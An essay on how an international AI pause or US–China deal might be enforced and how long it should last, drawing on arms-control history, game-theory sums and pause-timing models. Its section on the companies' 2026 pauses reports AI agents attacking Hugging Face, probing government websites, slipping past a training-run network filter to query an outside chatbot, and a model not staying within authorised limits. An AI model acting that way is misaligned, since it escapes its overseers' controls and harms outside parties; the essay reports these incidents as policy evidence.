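The United States and China could keep every promise to each other and still be overtaken by a country outside the agreement that built superintelligence. Such a country could also attract researchers who wanted to continue forbidden work, or host a secret project for one of the members. Its companies could sell AI services more cheaply because they wouldn't pay for inspections, and companies inside the agreement would then press their governments to leave. Small countries might also hesitate to join if members had to share the cost of monitoring.

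The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that a coalition can manage this without every country, as long as it includes those that hold most of the chips and the few that can make them. The supply chain depends on Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, and on high-bandwidth memory, which SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make in large quantities. If the United States, China and their close allies belonged to the coalition, a country outside it would find it virtually impossible to make modern AI chips, and its existing chips would gradually wear out.

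Members would offer outsiders access to supervised computing and technical help, and would pay part of the costs. Countries that still refused to join would lose access to chips and might face bans on their AI services. Members would forbid their citizens to assist prohibited research anywhere, and could arrest those who did. If a country seemed to be moving towards superintelligence, the coalition would first impose sanctions, then launch cyberattacks, and finally seize or disable the hardware.

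In the model, this would work well against a weak outsider. If the coalition had a 90 per cent chance of stopping the outsider, defection would be worth 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 50 = −35, even to a government with no fear of AI. The main weakness is that better methods would gradually let a country with few chips do more.

The argument is much less convincing when a founder leaves. MIRI's draft requires a departing member to spend 12 months helping to disable its own chip clusters, and after that it would still face the same measures as any outsider. A small country might comply, but the United States or China could refuse, and the remaining members would then have to act against a nuclear power with a large stock of chips. MIRI's team expects that if members weren't sure they could stop a departing state from racing ahead, those with enough hardware might abandon the agreement and race too. To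 restrain its two most important members, the coalition has to rely on the same uncertain threats as MAIM and Plan A.

Friedman adds that the allies (Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the European Union) would ask for security guarantees, exemptions and access to technology in return for controlling their exports. The coalition's founders should expect to grant some of these requests, because a coalition without the chip makers would be nearly useless.

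### Who would come out ahead?

Two governments can fear the same catastrophe and still disagree about who should lead afterwards, which Friedman considers Plan A's central political problem. The plan appeals to China because it would publish American algorithms and give Chinese companies time to catch up, but Washington is most likely to reject those terms. If the United States kept a decisive lead, Beijing would see the deal as a way of holding China down. Inspection can verify that both sides are complying with a deal, but it can't get them to agree on the terms.

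A small calculation shows when both states would accept a deal. Suppose the future is worth 100 if there is no catastrophe, and nothing if there is. Without a deal, Washington expects to win 70 of it and Beijing expects to win 50. Both can't be right, but each acts on its own estimate. If both put the risk of catastrophe at 40 per cent without a deal and 15 per cent with one, Washington will accept any share above 0.6 × 70 / 0.85, or about 49, and Beijing any share above about 35. These add up to less than 100, so a deal is possible. If both put the risk without a deal at only 20 per cent, and the risk with one is still 15 per cent, they demand about 66 and 47. These add up to more than 100, so no division can satisfy both.

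Fear of AI therefore makes a deal easier to reach, because each side will accept less, while optimism about winning makes each side demand more. 1a3orn thinks that China has good reason for optimism. It is perhaps eight months behind in AI models, but it leads in electricity, batteries, industrial robots and much else, and it may not believe that so short a lag could be fatal. Kokotajlo agrees that Chinese leaders probably think time is on their side and would not want a deal while they think so. He expects them to change their minds once they see that America's greater compute is keeping it ahead. He thinks the United States is probably less likely than China to want a deal, since the side that is behind generally has more reason to want one.

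This makes the timing difficult, because whatever makes one government more willing to make a deal tends to make the other less willing. A deal is easiest to reach when both are frightened and neither is sure of winning.

Kokotajlo treats the exact division as a matter for diplomats. The scenario already gives the United States a lasting advantage in compute in exchange for its algorithms, and negotiators could make it larger. But by Davidson's figures, the United States would go from having ten times China's compute before the deal to having less than twice as much in 2040. If the deal then failed, China would be far better placed to win the race than it is today. Davidson thinks this could end with a single global dictator, but he also thinks Plan A would reduce the risk of AI takeover by more than it would raise the risk of such a dictatorship. He would like to see versions that do more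 to preserve the present balance, which would make Washington more willing to agree but Beijing less so.

Each government must also be able to prove that it is complying. Kokotajlo worries that chip smuggling could ruin a deal both sides wanted, because the Chinese government itself might not know where all the smuggled chips were. American negotiators would suspect a secret project, and Chinese negotiators could not show that there wasn't one. He therefore favors either enforcing the export controls properly or repealing them. He says that, for a deal, it matters more that the Chinese government knows where China's chips are than that the American government does.

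Friedman would begin with much smaller steps than Plan A, such as crisis hotlines, joint tests for a few dangerous capabilities, and limited inspections of civilian data centres in return for some relief from export controls. Each government would risk little and could withdraw after giving notice. These steps would also show whether the two sides could settle a minor dispute before each made its economy vulnerable to the other. But if Kokotajlo is right that AI research could be fully automated by the end of 2028, governments that build trust one step at a time may still be at the first steps when the temptation to defect is greatest.

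## How long have comparable agreements and pauses lasted?

Calculations about incentives rest on invented numbers, so the table shows how long governments have kept six agreements that froze something dangerous or disputed. The six aren't a random sample, and any such list leaves out agreements that governments discussed but never concluded.

| Agreement | What it froze or capped | How the parties checked | How long it held | How it ended |
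|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test moratorium, 1958 | All American, British and Soviet nuclear tests | Each side's own instruments, with no agreed inspections | 2 years 10 months | The Soviet Union resumed testing |
| SALT I Interim Agreement, 1972 | American and Soviet launchers for long-range missiles | Satellites and other national means | 5 years, then informally until 1986 | It expired, and its replacement never came into force |
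| START I, 1991 | 6,000 warheads and 1,600 missiles and bombers on each side | On-site inspections, data exchanges and satellites | 15 years (1994–2009) | It expired on schedule |
| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers on each side | Up to 18 inspections a year, data exchanges and satellites | 15 years (2011–26), the last three without Russia's full participation | It expired without a successor |
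| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | Iran's enrichment and stockpile of uranium | Monitoring by the International Atomic Energy Agency | 2 years 4 months | The United States withdrew |
| Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | Territorial claims, military activity and nuclear explosions | The main parties may inspect any station at any time | 65 years so far | Still in force |

### How each one held or failed

The test moratorium looks most like a voluntary AI pause. Each of the three governments announced that it would stop testing while diplomats in Geneva negotiated a permanent ban, but they signed no agreement. President Eisenhower at first offered to stop for a year, and at the end of 1959 he declared the United States free to test again, though he promised to give notice. France, which had promised nothing, tested its first bomb in February 1960. In September 1961, during the Berlin crisis, the Soviet Union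 began a series of more than 50 tests in about two months, including the largest human-made explosion in history. A series of that size requires preparation, so Soviet scientists must have been preparing while the moratorium still held. In 1963 the same three governments signed a treaty, still in force, that bans all nuclear tests except underground ones.

The SALT I Interim Agreement had a term of five years, unless a fuller agreement replaced it sooner, and committed the United States and the Soviet Union to keep negotiating. They negotiated a fuller agreement, but the Senate never approved it, and the two governments kept observing limits informally until President Reagan abandoned them in 1986. A bigger weakness was that SALT I froze the number of launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile, so both countries fitted missiles with several warheads and expanded their arsenals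 without breaking the rules. A limit on training compute has the same gap, because developers can use better algorithms to train more capable models within the limit.

START I took nine years to negotiate, according to MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. Five months after the US and Soviet presidents signed it, the Soviet Union dissolved. Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan took over its obligations, and the last three gave up the nuclear weapons on their soil. START I still ran its full term. After a gap of 14 months, New START brought in the lower caps that the Quincy Institute lists. Inspectors stopped travelling in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never went back. When Russia suspended its participation in 2023, it said it would still respect the caps.

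*AI 2040* (quoted in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*) describes the START treaties as having fallen apart after thirty years. This is a little harsh, since START I ended on the date its negotiators had set and New START ended after the one extension its text allowed, though the effort to replace them failed. The Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START* (2026) reports that the Trump administration wants a multilateral approach that includes China, which is harder to arrange than another treaty between two countries. Kimball's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) describes the United States, Russia and China as all seeking to upgrade their arsenals. The Quincy Institute had suggested that Trump and Putin informally agree to keep the old caps while negotiators worked on something better, which would have been another interim regime.

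The Iran deal had intrusive inspections but did not last long. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent and to keep no more than 300 kilograms of it, and international inspectors repeatedly reported that it was complying. The United States still left in May 2018, after electing a president who thought the terms were bad. He could withdraw on his own authority because President Obama had not submitted the deal to the Senate as a treaty. Iran stayed within the limits for about another year, then began to exceed them.

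In Antarctica, seven countries had claimed territory by the 1950s, and the British, Argentine and Chilean claims overlapped. The Antarctic Treaty leaves these claims unresolved. Under its fourth article, no country gives up its claim by signing, and none may make a new claim or enlarge an old one. Nothing a country does while the treaty is in force strengthens or weakens its case, so a claimant loses nothing by waiting. The treaty has no end date. Since 1991 any of the main parties could have called a conference to review it, but none has.

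### What the lasting agreements had in common

Inspection explains less of the difference than one might expect. The Iran deal had extensive inspections but failed sooner than the nuclear test moratorium, which had no agreed inspections. Inspectors can catch a party that cheats in secret, but they can't stop one from leaving openly, as the Soviet Union did with the moratorium in 1961 and the United States did with the Iran deal in 2018.

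Countries had little to gain by leaving the agreements that lasted. Under START, each side had thousands of warheads, and a few hundred more would not have let it win a war. In Antarctica, nobody had found anything worth the cost of mining. In 1961, by contrast, the Soviet Union had new weapons it wanted to test.

Legal form may matter too. The two shortest-lived agreements rested on leaders' decisions, which they or their successors could reverse, whereas START and the Antarctic Treaty went through ratification. This is weak evidence, because governments are more likely to ratify an agreement they already want to keep. But it suggests a trade-off for AI, since a US president acting alone could make a deal with China quickly, but the next president could leave it just as quickly.

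An agreement can be worth having even if it ends. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025) reports that supporters value arms control for transparency, easier military planning and protection against surprise. The parties get these benefits every year that the agreement holds. But most of the value of an AI regime meant to solve alignment comes at the end. If it breaks down a year before researchers finish, the earlier years may provide only a better starting point for the next attempt.

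### Where the analogies fail

The Antarctic Treaty has the best record of the comparable agreements, but its circumstances were the least like those of advanced AI. Its parties could set their territorial dispute aside because the continent was worth little to them and waiting did not change anyone's position. Advanced AI is worth a great deal, companies are already profiting from it, and one country has most of the equipment needed to develop it. Waiting could also change countries' positions, since a country that leads today may not lead in ten years.

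START capped weapons that both sides had owned for decades and understood well. A hidden warhead would have added little to either side's large stock, but a hidden superintelligence might give its owner a decisive advantage. The nuclear test moratorium was also easier to verify than an AI pause would be, because seismographs in other countries can detect a large explosion but not a training run. The moratorium cost the civilian economy almost nothing, since no one sold nuclear tests to customers.

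The Iran deal restricted one fairly weak country in return for sanctions relief, whereas a US–China deal would restrict both sides, and each could hurt the other by leaving. The Iran deal's short duration is therefore better evidence about how elections affect agreements than about how two equal rivals would behave.

*What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on a possible AI treaty, adds the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to the comparisons. Countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them, and in exchange they could use nuclear power. The treaty came into force in 1970 for 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. MIRI's draft similarly offers outsiders supervised computing in exchange for restraint. But a nuclear power station cannot explode like a bomb, while the AI model that does the most useful research may also be the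 one people fear.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, makes a broader objection. It argues that Washington and Beijing both made a category error in their AI statements of July 2025 by treating AI as a class of weapons that inspectors can count and cap. It sees AI as a general-purpose capability, and the rivalry as an industrial competition over inputs such as compute, chip factories and talent. That description is right, but it doesn't rule out a treaty, because compute and chip factories are physical things that inspectors can count. A country would, however, give up far more under a cap on chips than under a cap on missiles, because it would lose some of everything that chips can do.

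### How yearly risk adds up

If a regime has the same chance *h* of breaking down every year, it survives *t* years with probability (1 − *h*)ᵗ, so small yearly risks add up quickly.

| Yearly risk of breakdown | Survives 10 years | Survives 20 years | Survives 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82% | 67% | 36% |
| 5% | 60% | 36% | 8% |
| 6.3% | 52% | 27% | 4% |
| 10% | 35% | 12% | Under 1% |

The third row corresponds to the 48 per cent ten-year estimate that Friedman reports from *AI 2040*. This figure is a judgement rather than a measured frequency. A participant in the AI Futures Project discussion describes the estimates in the scenario's supplement on how the deal might decline as "my probabilistic estimates". The figure also counts deals that are seriously impaired but have not ended, as New START was for its last three years, when its caps still applied.

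In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040, about 11 years after the 2029 deal. At a risk of 6.3 per cent a year, the deal would have a 49 per cent chance of lasting that long in good condition. The project prefers Plan A to Plan S partly because it thinks that even a well-implemented complete stop "would plausibly collapse within a decade or so". By the project's own figures, Plan A's deal is not much more likely to last, so the case for Plan A depends on how much alignment research gets done before the deal breaks down.

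Three of the six historical agreements and pauses broke down or were seriously impaired before the end of any agreed term: the moratorium, the Iran deal, and New START in 2023. Counting each only until its breakdown or planned end, the six lasted about 102 years in total, which gives a failure rate of about 3 per cent a year. Without the Antarctic Treaty, there were three failures in 37 years, or about 8 per cent a year. The chance of surviving ten years is 74 per cent at the lower rate and 43 per cent at the higher one, and *AI 2040*'s 52 per cent falls between them. The higher rate is probably the better guide because Antarctica is a poor match for AI, but three failures are weak evidence for any estimate.

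The risk may also change from year to year. Suppose half of all such deals are fragile, with a yearly risk of 15 per cent, and half are sturdy, with a yearly risk of 1 per cent. About 55 per cent survive ten years. Most of those left are sturdy, so 43 per cent survive twenty years and 30 per cent survive fifty. Suppose instead that the risk starts at 2 per cent and rises by one percentage point every year, because better algorithms weaken the limits and make cheating more rewarding. About 51 per cent survive ten years, but only 8 per cent survive twenty.

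Both patterns fit *AI 2040*'s ten-year estimate about equally well, so we can't tell from it whether a twenty-year regime is realistic. Habits of cooperation would lower the risk over time, as Kokotajlo hopes, but technical progress would raise it. Someone who wants a long halt needs to explain why cooperation would have the stronger effect.

### The companies' pauses of 2026

AI developers also paused some of their own work in 2026. OpenAI did so after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. In August, the company announced that it had stopped some reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task) on its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The pause covered training meant to prepare models for release. The largest run OpenAI had planned stayed on hold until 28 August, according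 to its *Path to Astra* (2026). The company began to release GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model, six days after restarting that run.

OpenAI announced a wider pause in September. On the 20th, an agent in a training run got past a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reported that OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training, evaluation and inference with tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the decision to agents that had probed American government websites during the summer. OpenAI set no end date this time, and said it would resume once it was confident it had additional safeguards. Reuters then reported that the company had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within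 its authorised limits in internal tests.

Anthropic described its own pause in a post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026). For several weeks it stopped using the reinforcement-learning environments it considered riskier, and it halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities.

Six months earlier, Anthropic had withdrawn a much larger commitment. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, the company had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped the pledge after about two years and five months, slightly longer than the Iran deal lasted. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

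These episodes show that a developer can stop expensive training at short notice, and that a frightening incident can lead it to do so. They also show that a company can leave a lot out of a pause when it sets the terms itself. OpenAI's August pause covered one kind of training, and the company decided what to stop and when to start again.

These pauses are much weaker evidence about a treaty between states. Two weeks is less than half of one per cent of ten years, and a company can accept a delay that short without expecting to lose its place in the market. OpenAI's rivals did not have to believe that it had stopped, so the pauses did not test verification. Engineers could also hope to fix the problems within weeks, whereas a long halt has to hold while nobody knows what the solution looks like. Anthropic's decision in February is better evidence about long commitments, because a company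 that takes the dangers seriously concluded that it could not promise to stop alone while others continued. This counts against relying on voluntary pauses, but it is also the usual argument for a binding agreement that covers everyone.

### From an open letter to a US–China channel

More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which asked the American government to support an international effort to control the pace of automated AI development. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) dates the letter to late July.

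The AI Futures Project followed on 5 August with options for regulating American companies first. The government could temporarily stop improvements in frontier capabilities, including in models that companies use only internally. It could require companies to devote perhaps 70 per cent of their compute to outside customers and 25 per cent to published safety work. It could forbid them to automate AI research with any model less than nine months old, or have independent assessors enforce a maximum level of risk. On 30 September Kokotajlo recommended to a Senate subcommittee that leading companies spend no more than about a tenth of their compute on AI research, though he has also suggested a limit of a fifth.

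In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed itself only to the first, which a company can do alone, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it. A few days later, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

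On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. According to the Associated Press, Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI. The accord is voluntary, no court can enforce it, and its reported terms set no limit on AI capabilities. Like the test moratorium, it depends on the continued goodwill of those who made it, although the moratorium did stop the tests.

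The step most relevant to a treaty came on 25 September 2026, when the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Neither restricts AI development, but they could reduce the suspicion that would make a later deal hard to keep. According to *Additional research for Plan A*, governments are likely to become more willing to act as AI's effects grow, though perhaps too late. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, and took almost nine more years to reach SALT I. At that speed, the US-China channel would lead to the first limits in about 2035, when AI in Plan A's scenario has already reached the level of top experts.

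## How long should the interim period last?

Governments that agreed on limits would also have to decide how long to keep them. A longer wait gives researchers more time to make superintelligence safe, but it also gives the regime more time to collapse and leaves the world exposed to other disasters.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished two kinds of risk that bear on this choice. A *state risk* comes from being in a certain condition and grows with the time spent in it. For example, as long as countries have nuclear weapons, there is some chance of nuclear war every year. A *transition risk* comes from moving from one condition to another, and people face it once, however long they have waited. Launching the first superintelligence carries this kind of risk. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) notes that Bostrom called it a "step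 risk" and that Ord renamed it in *The Precipice*.

Let *p*(*t*) be the chance that superintelligence causes a catastrophe if people launch it after waiting *t* years, and let *h* be the yearly risk of some other catastrophe while they wait. The chance of avoiding both is

*S*(*t*) = e^(−*ht*) × (1 − *p*(*t*)).

This is highest when its derivative is zero, which gives

−*p*′(*t*) = *h*(1 − *p*(*t*)).

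The left side is how much another year of waiting lowers the transition risk. The right side is the state risk that year adds, counted only for cases where the launch would have gone well. When *p* is small, the right side is close to *h*. People should therefore keep waiting while another year would lower the transition risk by more than the state risk it adds. Binder's model leads to the same rule.

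### A worked example

Suppose launching today carries a 30 per cent risk of catastrophe, and research lowers that risk to 0.3e^(−*t*/5) after *t* years, a fall of almost a fifth every year. The best wait is 5 ln(0.3 + 0.06/*h*) years.

| Yearly cost of waiting (*h*) | Best wait | Launch risk by then | Chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 4 years | 13% | 77% |
| 1% | 9 years | 5% | 87% |
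| 0.1% | 20 years | 0.5% | 97% |

The right length for the interim period depends most on how much is lost with each year of waiting, mainly because reasonable estimates of that loss differ so widely. By contrast, doubling the launch risk from 30 to 60 per cent would add only about three and a half years to each wait.

Slower research lengthens the best wait, but only up to a point. In the example, research cuts the launch risk by about two-thirds every five years. With a loss of 1 per cent for each year of waiting, the best wait is about five and a half years if the same cut takes two years instead, and 12 years if it takes ten. If it takes 50, people should launch at once because they would gain too little by waiting.

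The example also assumes that research never gets stuck. If progress stopped after five years because nobody could learn more without studying a stronger system, there would be no point in waiting longer, even at 0.1 per cent.

### Decades or a century?

Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, gives four reasons for finishing the interim period within a few decades. Three are breakdown, covert projects and ever cheaper technology. The fourth, which he says the scenario's main text leaves out, is that AI could protect people from other dangers, such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics, falling birth rates and increasingly dysfunctional politics. He doesn't worry much about these over the next five years. But as a delay goes on, the risk from AI falls while the other risks rise, and he thinks people will have waited too long by the time the two are equal.

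The rule supports his view. In the example, if the loss from waiting is 1 per cent a year, the launch risk takes 17 years to fall to 1 per cent, about eight years longer than the best wait. Alexander thinks this consideration alone would allow a slightly longer delay than the other three would, but still decades rather than centuries.

The yearly downside of waiting should also include the risk that the regime breaks down. *AI 2040*'s estimate implies a breakdown risk of 6.3 per cent a year. If the race afterwards would be 40 percentage points more likely to end in catastrophe than an orderly launch, breakdown alone adds about 2.5 percentage points a year to the risk of catastrophe, and the best wait in the example is between four and five years. If the launch risk starts at 60 per cent instead of 30, the best wait is about eight years, which is closer to the decade or so that Plan A allows.

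Alexander expects the drawbacks of waiting to shrink sharply once aligned AI systems control the nuclear weapons, which happens in 2040 in the scenario. If those systems then needed until 2100 to be sure that superintelligence was safe, he would let them take that long. He wants to get quickly through the years when rival governments have to hold the deal together, but he is much less concerned with reaching superintelligence quickly.

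The commenter who wants to dismantle the chip industry hopes instead that a century of ordinary political progress would leave governments much better able to handle AI. If this is right, but politics reduces the launch risk only a tenth as fast as research does in the example, the risk falls from 30 to 4 per cent over a century. The best wait is then about 92 years if the yearly loss from waiting is 0.1 per cent, but only 20 years if it is 0.5 per cent. At 1 per cent, it is best not to wait at all.

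So the argument for a century works only if the century is very safe. Dismantling the chip industry would make it safer by giving diplomats time to repair a broken deal. But the commenter's model is Europe's path to peace over the past hundred years, which included the Second World War. The argument is stronger for dangers that technical research can't remove and only better politics would reduce, such as a leader using an aligned AI to seize power.

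### The people alive now

Ageing is also a state risk, and for any one person it is far larger than the risk of nuclear war. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks which launch date would be best for people alive today. His results give no weight to future generations, which he leaves to later work. Kokotajlo compares Plan A to Russian roulette, but Bostrom thinks developing superintelligence is more like risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might be able to cure disease and ageing.

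His simplest model compares launching now with never launching. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If medicine kept everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching raises life expectancy if the chance *x* that it kills everyone satisfies

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97 per cent. If medicine added only 20 years of life, the threshold would be 33 per cent.

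Maximising life expectancy can mean taking a terrible bet. A gamble with a 96 per cent chance of dying now and a 4 per cent chance of living another 1,400 years would raise remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 56, but hardly anyone would accept it. Later versions of Bostrom's model allow for the possibility that people may value an extra year less when they already expect to live for centuries.

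He then lets the launch risk fall over time. Write *p*₀ for the risk today, *r* for the rate at which it falls, *m*₀ = 1/40 for the yearly death rate before the launch and *m*₁ = 1/1,400 for the rate after it. The best wait is

*t* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or no wait at all if this is negative. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes these results:

| Yearly fall in launch risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
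|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Bostrom also varies what people care about. In the case with a 50 per cent risk that falls by 10 per cent a year, the best wait rises from 9.4 to 11.3 years if people value each later year 3 per cent less than the one before. It drops to 6.7 years if life after the launch would also be twice as good, then rises to 8.4 if extra years also matter less to people who already have many. People who are old, ill or very poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so they have more reason to want an early launch.

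Another version of Bostrom's model assumes that researchers learn fastest once they have the actual system to study. The risk then falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first few months, 25 per cent for the next year, and 10 per cent or less after that. The best pause once the system exists usually lasts between a few months and a few years. Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", because in many cases the best plan in his model is to build the system sooner than companies otherwise would and then pause.

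This favors a late stop, as in Plan A, over a halt today. But the result depends heavily on the assumed burst of learning, and nobody has measured how fast researchers would learn from a system that doesn't exist yet. A late stop also requires governments or companies to be able to stop just when the system is most valuable.

### How fast are people dying?

In the tenth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* (2026), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, disputes the annual death rate of 1/40 that Bostrom uses. That rate would mean that 2.5 per cent of people die each year, but about 60 million of the world's 8 billion people do, or 0.75 per cent. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day supports Carlsmith, since it comes to 62 million a year.

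If the launch risk is 20 per cent and falls by a tenth every year, Bostrom's formula gives a best wait of eight months. Correcting the death rate to 0.75 per cent raises it to about 11 years. That rate is right for the next few years, but it is too low for a long wait, because the people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age. The best wait for them is therefore probably between the two figures.

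Better medicine would make waiting less harmful. In Bostrom's example, if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 per cent within five years, a 50-year wait would harm them less than a ten-year wait does now. Plan A relies on something similar, since its expert-level AI systems cure diseases while the world waits. Bostrom doubts that systems just short of AGI would lower death rates quickly, because new treatments need long trials and then take time to reach most of the world.

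Carlsmith also thinks that ignoring future people in such a decision is "a morally glaring omission". He puts the existential risk to humanity from causes other than AI at about 0.1 per cent a year. On his figures, waiting is worthwhile as long as each year lowers the launch risk by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks alignment research could easily reduce the risk at that rate for some years, but perhaps not for decades. In the worked example, his two rates give best waits of about 11 and 20 years.

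Who decides may therefore matter as much as how good the research is. Binder found that a launch risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more risk. A dying billionaire, for instance, has a much higher yearly risk of dying than humanity does. Better safety techniques might persuade such a person to launch sooner, so Binder warns that spreading these techniques may not always reduce existential risk.

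Other critics worry about how people will use Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads it as mostly a case for rushing, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. At 58, he is one of the people whose interests the paper considers, and he fears that a rush would kill him before he is 65. In an online discussion of the paper, a commenter expects people to quote the surgery comparison and forget the assumptions behind it. Someone who appears to be Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the paper's moral stance all things considered, but thinks it could be part of a more plausible view. The paper also warns that its results do not by themselves support any policy, which is a fair defence of the analysis. But "swift to harbor" is still advice, and the case for it is much weaker for anyone who cares about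 future generations.

### Does a pause store up a sudden jump?

Chips and training methods may keep improving while a regime limits what developers can train. The unused potential is called an *overhang*. When the limits end, developers could use it all at once, and AI might suddenly become much more capable. Bostrom lists this among the ways a pause could backfire. He adds that people would have missed the chance to learn from weaker systems and adapt to them.

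The machine-learning researcher Nora Belrose made a well-known version of this objection in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, a September 2023 essay written while people were still debating the proposed six-month pause. She argued that a pause would make a sudden jump more likely and deprive alignment researchers of stronger models to test their ideas on.

Suppose AI is five steps away from being dangerous and advances one step a year. Without a pause, it becomes dangerous in five years. Now suppose governments stop all training for five years, but better chips and methods allow a jump of three steps as soon as the pause ends. If progress then returns to its old pace, AI becomes dangerous after seven years, two years later than without the pause. The last two steps still take two years, but before them researchers have spent five years with unchanged models instead of three years with steadily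 better ones. Whether they learn more or less depends on how much each new generation of models would have taught them.

*Against “argument from overhang risk”* criticizes three assumptions behind the objection: that its supporters know roughly where the danger begins, that the jump after a pause would recover all the progress the pause had prevented, and that lessons from harmless models apply to dangerous ones. The essay denies that an overhang makes pausing more dangerous than not pausing, even if the third assumption is true. This is right about timing in the example, because even a jump of all five steps would not make AI dangerous any sooner than it would have been without a pause. The argument is less convincing about preparation, because such a jump would leave no time to study the models in between.

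Some people have also concluded that developers should get as much capability as possible out of existing AI now, so that nobody is surprised later. Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* calls this argument dangerous. It argues that progress compounds, so a small push today could bring a lethal system significantly closer, and that the effects would add up if every alignment researcher reasoned this way. The second point is stronger, because if progress doubles every year, being a tenth further ahead today brings every later level forward by only about seven weeks.

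The size of an overhang depends on what the regime restricts. It would be largest if governments limited training but let companies keep building chips and publishing methods. MIRI's treaty would leave a smaller one because it also restricts research and could cap chip production. How the regime ends matters too. Carlsmith thinks it is misleading to imagine a single pause after which the race resumes unchanged. He would prefer limits that continue at every stage and rise when developers meet the safety standard for the next stage. Developers would then use up the overhang gradually, unless the regime broke down and set off the very fast race that Davidson fears.

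### Building the brakes

Carlsmith's main proposal is that the world gain the ability to restrain AI development, then use it if the evidence shows that safety requires restraint. He calls this "building the brakes". People who disagree about the danger could still support the proposal, because it does not commit them to a pause of any particular length.

A simple example shows how much the ability to pause might reduce risk. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy, with a launch risk of 2 per cent, or hard, with a launch risk of 60 per cent. Suppose also that a pause would cut the 60 per cent to 20 but add 5 points of other risk in either case. If nobody can pause, the average risk is 31 per cent. Pausing regardless of the evidence lowers it to 16 per cent, and pausing only when alignment proves hard lowers it to 13.5. Most of the reduction comes from being able to pause, and good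 evidence about how hard alignment is adds another 2.5 points.

Some opponents of restraint accept that there are realistic cases in which humanity survives only by slowing down. Carlsmith writes that their position in those cases amounts to "our plan is to die".

He also thinks the incentives may be better than people assume. Carlsmith imagines two countries that each face a 50 per cent chance of extinction if they build superintelligence first, 60 per cent if their rival does, and 10 per cent if both go slowly. If the rival is rushing, a country has reason to rush too. But if the rival is going slowly, rushing would raise the risk from 10 to 50 per cent, so the country may prefer to go slowly as well. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, but here each side's choice depends on what it expects of the other.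 The situation is stable whether both countries rush or both go slowly, and a government that insists its rival will never cooperate may help make that true. Carlsmith acknowledges that the argument fails if one side doesn't believe in the danger.

He concedes several other difficulties:

- Governments may never find the political will for an international agreement, although the Allies' effort in the Second World War shows how much they can do when they are frightened enough.
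- Better algorithms would let hidden projects catch up, and monitoring algorithmic research closely enough to prevent this could itself be frightening.
- International enforcement could concentrate power, and a pause could cost democracies their lead over authoritarian states.
- Campaigns for restraint could provoke a backlash or simply fail, in which case people might have used the effort better elsewhere.

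Approving new systems is another problem, which a complete stop avoids. Within one country, a company can show a regulator its methods in confidence, as aircraft makers do. An international body would employ people from rival states, so the United States would expect anything it showed them to reach Beijing and any hidden Chinese project. Publishing the methods, as Plan A proposes, would remove the need for secrecy, but the leading country would lose its advantage. Carlsmith hopes that AI-assisted checking or more neutral evaluators might help, but does not claim to have a solution.

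He concludes that a large coalition could probably hold back dangerous AI for at least a few years, and that those years would be the most valuable for alignment research. He doubts a pause could last decades. He also rejects the view that people worried about AI should give up technical work and campaign only for a ban.

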